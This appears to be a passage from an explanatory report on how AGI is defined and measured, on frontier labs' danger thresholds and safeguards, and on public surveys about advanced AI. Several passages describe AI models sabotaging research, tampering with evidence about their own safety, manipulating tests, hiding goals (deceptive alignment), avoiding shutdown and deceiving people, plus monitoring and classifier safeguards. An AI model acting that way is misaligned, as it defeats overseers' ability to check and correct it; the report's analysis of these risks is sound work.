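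The scheme is still mostly a plan. The paper identifies large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which are some of the areas where current models might do worst. It also recommends testing an AI together with its tools and surrounding software, while acknowledging that the AI's measured intelligence will then depend partly on them. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

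Such a profile would not measure danger directly. The paper treats a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks and how well its values match people's, as a separate subject that also needs testing. Two systems with identical profiles could behave very differently when asked to help with a crime.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, rates a model's general capability with a single number. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas of ability from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth and measured with tests adapted from those designed for people. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57 percent. The models do well in areas that depend on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories.

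The score makes progress easy to follow, but high scores can mislead. A model with full marks in nine of the ten areas and zero in memory would score 90 percent, which sounds close to AGI. But an employee who could not remember anything from one day to the next could not do most jobs. A chart of all ten scores would make the gap in memory visible.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure without categories, called the time horizon. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Its time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any week-long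 tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 20 November 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

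A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner. By definition the model fails half of these tasks, so the figure doesn't show that anyone can safely leave them to it. On DeepMind's grid, the measure would mostly describe how deep a general system's abilities go in one field. It has little to do with breadth, since a long time horizon in software wouldn't show that the same model could teach a class or settle a family dispute.

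Because the scale has no categories, someone who worries about AI that can carry out a month-long cyberattack unaided can ask when time horizons for that kind of work will reach a month, without first deciding whether the system is an AGI. But no number on the scale marks the point at which to worry, so people have to choose one for themselves.

### Who chooses the tasks

All of these scales involve choices that measurement cannot settle. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that definitions of AGI often look technical but contain unstated value judgments. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, which excludes unpaid care for an elderly parent. DeepMind's grid treats physical tasks as optional, which leaves out much of what a carpenter or a nurse knows. Each choice affects whether a machine counts as an AGI, and so whether warnings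 or promises about AGI apply to it.

The choice of weights can greatly change a model's score. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten areas equally to reward breadth, so a model with zero for memory and full marks in everything else scores 90 percent. If memory were worth 30 percent of the total, the same model would score 70 percent. No experiment could determine the correct weight, because it depends on what people want from such a machine.

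Defenders of explicit levels can reply that numbers and thresholds make these choices visible. A critic can see that "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults and argue for a different figure or comparison group, but an executive who simply announces AGI provides no such details to dispute. Morris and colleagues also want the tasks to reflect what people value socially and artistically as well as economically. They did not propose a set of tests, partly because they thought a wide range of people and organisations should help choose it.

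This answers the complaint that the choices are hidden, but *Unsocial Intelligence* also asks for democratic and participatory ways of making them, which a published table does not provide. A nurse can now see that the grid makes her physical skills optional, but she has no say in changing it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies a similar weakness. Several published levels are harder to redefine quietly than a single threshold, but no fixed procedure governs how the levels or the tests may change. The paper's concern is that such changes remain at the discretion of a company that builds the systems being graded, though the paper does not accuse DeepMind of grading models to suit itself.

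## Laboratories' thresholds for particular dangers, 2023 to 2026

AI companies use danger thresholds to judge whether a model could, for example, help someone make nerve gas. Each threshold is a specified capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A model's position on DeepMind's grid or OpenAI's five-level ladder doesn't show whether it has such a capability. A model can cross a danger threshold while it is still poor at most other things, and nobody has to settle first whether it is an AGI.

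Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had such policies, and eight of them had set conditions for halting development.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. "ASL" referred to models as well as safeguards, so it was partly a category of AI, like "AGI".

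Anthropic later abandoned most of its sequence of levels. In October 2024 it restricted the term "ASL" to safeguards, which it tied to specific capabilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become useful to a weapons maker well before it could do an engineer's research, or the other way round. TechTalks had similarly criticized the "false continuum" from narrow AI to superintelligence.

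The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets thresholds for four dangers:

1. AI that helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
2. AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
3. AI that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
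4. AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where fast progress could upset international security, including AI itself.

For known weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to produce or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. Anthropic's staff test the model, collect other evidence and write an argument about the remaining risk, without the company setting a pass mark in advance.

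Anthropic gives models past this threshold what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

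In its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Crossing the second would mean that a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

That is hard to test, as the results for the next version show. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model on scientific problems. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,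 and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed.

The sabotage threshold bears most directly on beliefs about control. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Reliance and access depend on how people use the AI, so a system could become dangerous in this way if its owner gave it more passwords, even if it became no more intelligent.

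Someone who expects people to lose control only of a superintelligence would not look for that danger there. Anthropic's September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### A threshold for the pace of research

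The fourth danger resembles Good's intelligence explosion, which Urban placed between AGI and superintelligence. Anthropic describes its threshold as an attempt to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". Its models would cross the threshold if they became able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration.

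Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because twice the effort may bring less than twice the progress.

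Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted evidence and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In the example above, that would be roughly a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

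On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for its share offering that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first judgment concerns a single model and the second where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz rejects the judgment about the model, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

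A threshold based on the pace of research does not fit into the sequence of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. Staff, chips and several generations of models all contribute to that pace, so deciding whether the latest Claude is an AGI would not settle whether the danger has begun. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. Research could therefore accelerate before any one system matches the people it works with, although popular accounts place that acceleration after AGI.

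Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans unusually ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' tendencies. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

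### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, a test version from December 2023, already set limits on releasing or developing models according to their level of risk. It also created a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety decisions, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" threshold and a more severe "Critical" one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. A model could do this while being very poor at teaching or law.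 In biology, a model reaches High if it can help novices create known threats, which is close to Anthropic's first threshold.

OpenAI runs automated tests for these abilities and has experts examine the model more deeply where needed. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous before release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

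OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI puts less settled dangers in a separate group called "Research Categories". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, although the 2023 version of the framework had tracked persuasion.

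OpenAI still bases its approach on the 2025 framework. In May 2026, it added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model could enable severe harm if the company added no further protection. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025, the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones.

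In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A very persuasive chatbot might reach it even if it couldn't do most jobs. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the same danger, so a company's list of thresholds reflects its judgment about which harms to include.

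Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which should show when a model is approaching a threshold, and applies some safeguards in advance. Its safeguards include tighter security and limits on how people can use the model. The company then writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before any broad release.

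The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the company merged its sections on misalignment and machine-learning research and introduced Tracked Capability Levels alongside its Critical Capability Levels. The merger makes sense if a model that helps build its successor is also best placed to tamper with it.

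### How the frameworks differ from the three-part sequence

| | Three-part sequence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people grade | A system's general ability | Help with weapons, scope for sabotage, pace of research | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Abilities linked to weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
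| Can danger begin before AGI? | Yes, but most explainers link extinction only to superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What control depends on | Mainly how intelligent the system is | The system's tendencies, its access and its safeguards | The system and its safeguards | The system and its safeguards |
| How people test a level | No agreed test | Tests and a written argument about risk | Automated tests and expert review | Early-warning tests and a safety case |

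All three companies treat control as depending partly on what people do. Amodei argues in general terms that AI development does not carry fixed odds of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can examine its workings, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

Intelligence still matters in these frameworks. Anthropic warns that advanced systems may detect and manipulate tests, and that at the research threshold people should suspect that AI has tampered with the evidence about AI. Safeguards are therefore harder to check in more capable models, and this was much of Vinge's worry about confinement. The popular view that control gets harder from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence is partly right, but it leaves out the difference that safeguards make at any given level.

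### One model with two sets of release terms

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

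The categories narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence give both versions the same label. Someone following IBM's page would call them both narrow, and someone who agreed with Greg Brockman about "the AGI era" might call them both AGI. Neither label explains why a hospital's security team may use one version while a stranger may use only the other.

Danger thresholds explain the pairing of Fable and Mythos, at least for biology. Anthropic had already judged that the previous version could help a novice with a known weapon, so it needed to keep the public from getting that help. It relies on classifiers for Fable and more on vetting users for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the pair in June. At launch, a weaker model answered the queries that Fable's safeguards caught. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the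 queries were harmless.

Cybersecurity is not among the four dangers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic tests for it separately and uses similar reasoning to restrict access. Under OpenAI's framework, the same model would face formal thresholds in both fields.

The terms of access can also change while the model stays the same. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It continued to block virology and toxicology work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Access had widened even faster earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model of this class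 and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version.

Critics could take that speed as a sign that the original caution was exaggerated or that Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure. Anthropic answers that it had built safeguards in the meantime and deliberately set them to block more than necessary. That answer depends on the safeguards working, because a person who found a reliable way around Fable's classifiers would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical breach of this kind in Fable 5.1.

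The example mostly concerns misuse by people. A classifier that blocks a user's question about toxins would do little to stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company. Anthropic addresses that danger by restricting its models' access, monitoring what they do and testing them for deceptive tendencies, measures that users of Fable don't see.

### Who checks the companies

The companies write these thresholds, decide when their models have crossed them and can revise them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In 2024 it downgraded a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not need those safeguards.

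Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026. It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose influence. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

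The argument is plausible, but if every company makes it about its competitors, none will stop. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that depend on what its competitors have. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The release pause in November suggests that a company can hold back without a fixed rule, though it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

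On 8 July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its research threshold. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI makes that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Such timing can make even a reasonable revision look bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing the threshold, and the company announced in November that it had met the revised version. Still, outsiders have little way to tell whether a company revised a threshold to clarify it or to avoid meeting it.

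Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". In the weapons exercise, he wanted to know what score would have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic explained in 2024 that fixed tests may miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests change often. Flexible judgment may well produce better decisions, but it makes it hard to show that the company broke its own rules.

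Anthropic's early policy was specific enough for the company to identify its own lapses. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

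Mowshowitz raises a different objection to OpenAI's framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that the framework covers only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure, so a new kind of harm could fall outside it. OpenAI can reply that its Research Categories leave room for less settled dangers, and that safeguards need a definite target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The newsletter review of Google DeepMind's framework similarly objects that the framework relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

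Outside review is one remedy. When METR reviewed Anthropic's work, its evaluators saw extensive private data and publicly disagreed with the company about a threshold. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the information might increase the danger under review, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

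Law is the other remedy, and Anthropic itself favours having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. GovAI reports that company frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, and by limiting the speed of AI development.

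Few people are likely to read a 21-page policy, but news reports can convey its main idea without its vocabulary. Eadicicco's CNN story about the November pause also appeared on a San Diego television station's website. Readers could learn from it that a company had held back its most advanced models until safety measures caught up, and could follow the reasoning without having an opinion on whether those models were narrow or general.

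## Surveys that name general or superhuman AI, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, pollsters began asking the public directly about AGI, superintelligence and AI that is smarter than people. Most of these surveys are American. Compared with earlier work, these surveys come closer to testing whether people see more advanced categories of AI as more dangerous, and whether they expect to lose control of only the most advanced AI. But questions about different categories usually differ in other ways too.

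### When people expect AGI

In the summer of 2023, the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, asked 1,099 American adults how many years it would be until someone created the first "artificial general intelligence". It also asked, in the same words, about "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". The median guess was two years for AGI and five years for each of the others.

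The questions were part of a one-off supplement to the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain that they deliberately left the three terms undefined to record how people responded to the words alone.

The order is strange by most experts' definitions, because an AGI is already at the human level and should not arrive three years before human-level AI. The most likely explanation is that people took "general" in its everyday sense, as in "general knowledge", which means knowing a little about many things without necessarily being an expert in any. In mid-2023 many people had only recently first used a chatbot that would discuss any subject, often badly, so an AI that was general in this sense may have seemed close. The Sentience Institute interprets the answers in much the same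 way, as a forecast that AI will first become general and soon afterwards reach human and superhuman ability. Some specialists also set the bar this low, including Agüera y Arcas, who thought the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs.

The medians are too crude to prove this. They leave out everyone who answered "never", so each one describes only the people who expected that system. People with little idea may also have picked a round number such as five for both, which would make it look as if they expected human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time, even if nobody had thought about the gap between them.

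Forecasters who work from detailed definitions can also predict milestones in an odd order. In December 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032. On other questions, they expected "weak" AGI in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years later, roughly four years before AGI. Each question had its own criteria, and those for AGI were stricter.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI development would lead to computers or robots able to "perform all types of jobs as well as humans". The paper treats this as a question about AGI, though respondents never saw the term. Of those who answered, 71.6 percent said it would never happen.

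Replacing a term with a description is only one of the differences between the two surveys:

- The Swedish researchers first asked whether the machines would come at all, and only people who said yes gave a date. The American question assumed that somebody would create an AGI and asked when.
- The Swedish figures count "never" as an answer, while the American medians exclude it.
- "All types of jobs" includes physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out or treat as optional.
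- The Swedish researchers invited a random sample of the population, of whom a quarter replied. The Sentience Institute recruited from online panels.

Fors Connolly and colleagues published the full distribution of dates, so we can check how the treatment of "never" answers affects the comparison. Among Swedes who expected machines to do every job, the median was just over ten years away. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, it was about 15 years. Even with the "never" answers excluded, Swedes therefore expected these machines much later than Americans, whose corresponding figures were two and five years.

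The requirement that AI do every job probably explains much of the rest. In a 2023 survey cited by Fors Connolly and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. For automating all occupations, the date was 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the specialists' estimate by 69 years, so it could easily make members of the public more sceptical.

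The Swedish answers also do not follow the three-part sequence. About 34 percent expected superintelligent machines that people could not control, but only 28 percent expected machines that could do all jobs as well as people. Anyone who thinks of AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence should find AGI at least as likely as superintelligence. Respondents may have imagined a superintelligence as extremely cunning but unable to do some practical jobs, such as fitting a kitchen.

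Reading a description of advanced AI does not always make people sceptical that it will arrive soon. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed American adults who had read a paragraph each about "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI". It reports that 49 percent expected the first within two years and the same share expected the second within five. These dates are close to the AIMS medians for AGI and superintelligence, which is some evidence against the idea that Americans expected AGI so soon only because they misread "general".

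In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked American citizens how AI would compare in ten years with professionals in 22 kinds of work. No majority expected AI to do better in any of them. Translation came closest, at 45 percent. Only 33 percent thought AI would run a business at least as well as a professional, although the institute's description of expert-level AI had included carrying out business plans for years without human help. The polls questioned different people, but the gap is large. Many of those who expect expert-level AI within two years have probably not compared that forecast with what they think AI will be able to do.

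### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's survey is especially useful because the same 2,000 people judged two of the higher categories. Bryson Gillette conducted it in the autumn of 2025. Respondents first read about expert-level AI, which can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and rated lists of its benefits and risks. They then read about superhuman AI, which significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and rated different lists. The two descriptions are close to AGI and superintelligence, though neither term appears in them.

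The table combines the institute's figures with those in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The first two rows are averages across all the benefits or risks on each list.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Called a benefit a good reason to develop it | 68% | 60% |
| Called a risk a good reason not to develop it | 62% | 65% |
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
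| Not until proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Support for never developing the technology rose by 13 points, while ratings of its risks barely changed and its benefits became somewhat less appealing. The survey results are not enough to show that people reject superhuman AI because of less appealing benefits rather than greater fear.

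Much of the apparent fall in appeal from expert-level to superhuman AI may come from differences between the two lists of benefits. Curing diseases was the most popular reason to develop expert-level AI, at 83 percent. The closest item on the superhuman list was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58 percent called a good reason. Many people would like a cure for cancer but don't want to end death, and in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, the prospect of living forever worried almost as many people as it excited. Only one benefit, competing with other countries, appeared on both lists, and its rating hardly changed, from 60 percent for expert-level AI to 59 percent for superhuman AI.

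Respondents rated how good a reason each risk was for not developing the technology, not how likely it was, so the ratings don't measure fear. Someone might call loss of control an excellent reason to stop in both cases but expect it only with superhuman AI. Her rating would then stay the same from one category to the next, even though her fear rose sharply. The scale may also have confused people. While 66 percent called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23 percent called it a bad one. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have lost track of the double negative.

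All respondents read about expert-level AI before superhuman AI, which could have inflated the rise in "never" answers. Someone who had already said that companies should not build expert-level AI until somebody has proved it safe could only express more caution about superhuman AI by answering "never". The figures fit this explanation. Support for waiting until the technology is safe fell by six points as support for "never" rose by 13, so overall opposition grew by only seven points, from 57 percent to 64. The share in favour of going ahead hardly changed.

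The descriptions also differed in tone. The text about expert-level AI said that critics warn of "significant risks", while the text about superhuman AI said "extreme risks". The first mentioned teaching university courses, and the second mentioned outmanoeuvring human organisations and planning military campaigns. The second also said that, in the view of many researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents thought that one would quickly lead to the other. They were more sceptical of a rapid transition than Tim Urban, whose staircase analogy depends on one.

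The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, has a position of its own and presented the results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers to proceed with caution, which is a good reason to inspect the wording. But both descriptions mentioned the arguments of supporters and critics, and the superhuman description referred to "enormous benefits" where the other referred to "many". The fixed order and the unequal lists are more serious faults, regardless of who sponsored the survey.

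Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 71 percent opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions and 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, so their overall opposition barely differed between the two categories. The figures were 58 and 64 percent among moderate scorers, and 45 and 49 percent among low scorers. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid shutdown, and fewer than half got either of these right. A high score therefore partly measures the belief that present AI is dangerous, which would make high scorers more opposed to advanced AI even if the rest of their knowledge made no difference.

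### Bans and the alternatives to them

In the AIMS supplement, 63 percent of people with an opinion supported "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The statement combines general and superhuman AI, although an AGI need not be smarter than people. Someone who opposes only smarter-than-human AI could agree with it, and so could someone who also opposes human-level AI.

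Other bans in the same survey were more popular. According to the Sentience Institute, 70 percent wanted a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI, 71 percent a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72 percent a ban on robot-human hybrids. If people wanted bans mainly because they feared superior intelligence, a ban on smarter-than-human AI should have been among the most popular. The institute suggests that support for some of the other bans may reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky. The same could be true of support for a ban on AGI.

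People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown in a survey. The AIMS supplement shows this unusually clearly because it included one statement supporting regulation to slow AI down and another opposing it. About 71 percent agreed with the first and 37 percent with the second. These add up to 108 percent, which suggests that a fair number of people agreed with both.

A forced choice reduces this problem because respondents cannot agree with both sides. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls on advanced AI for policymakers and the press, gave 1,007 likely American voters three such choices. One option was to ban building AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved that it would be safe. Another was to require the most advanced models to meet safety and security standards. The third was to impose no new rules on companies and hold users responsible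 for anything illegal they did with AI. *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording.

| Choice | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or standards | 21% | 66% | not offered |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | not offered | 17% |
| Standards or no regulation | not offered | 78% | 8% |

Support for a ban changed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered, even though the same people saw almost the same description of the ban each time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, moving from expert-level to superhuman AI raised support for "never" by 13 points. The polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but the options a pollster offers can evidently matter much more than the category of AI.

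The answers are consistent, because most voters seem to prefer standards, would accept a ban if they couldn't have them, and like the absence of regulation least. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) therefore treats the 63 percent as mainly a rejection of leaving AI unregulated. The standards option also promised safeguards to stop AI from "evading human control", so it could appeal even to voters who were terrified of losing control. Someone who doubted that the safeguards would work might prefer the ban, but the question gave no reason to doubt them.

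This affects how to interpret the AIMS figure, because a survey that asks only whether people support a ban on smarter-than-human AI leaves them to imagine the alternative. If many imagine companies doing as they please, 63 percent is the share who prefer a ban to that, and a much smaller share might prefer a ban to strict rules. The two 63 percent figures match by coincidence, since the polls were three years apart and asked about different bans.

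The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern when it asked voters about something more familiar, local data centres. Given a choice between data centres with no AI-specific rules and no data centres, 57 percent chose no data centres. Only 38 percent did when the data centres came with safety rules and job protections.

How a survey recruits participants can also affect its results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups of Americans who answered the AIMS questions in late 2024. One group came from survey panels and was chosen to match the census on age, education, income and other characteristics. The other came from Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants. A ban on sentient AI had 66 percent support in the first group and 57 percent in the second. Demographic differences did not reliably explain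 the gaps between the groups. This nine-point gap is larger than the rise in overall opposition between expert-level and superhuman AI, so a difference of that size between two separate polls may have nothing to do with which category they named.

### What people believe about control

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about control. Each had overwhelming support:

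- There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems (86 percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed).
- The risk of losing control of increasingly powerful AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it (84 percent and 7 percent).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it (82 percent and 8 percent).

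These are mostly views about what companies and governments should do. A person can want an off switch as a precaution without expecting to need it. The second statement mentions a serious risk but combines that claim with a request to Congress, and someone who thinks the risk is small may still want Congress to look into it. The poll included no opposing argument with any of the three statements, though it did with most of its other policy questions.

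The results still offer some evidence that people's worries about control are not limited to superintelligence. Voters wanted the off switch for "the most powerful AI systems", which could include systems that already exist, at least as much as they wanted proof of control over AI smarter than humans. Similarly, in the Future of Life Institute's figures, 64 percent thought the chance of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 66 percent thought the chance of systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. If people worried about losing control only of superhuman AI, the figure for expert-level AI should have been much lower.

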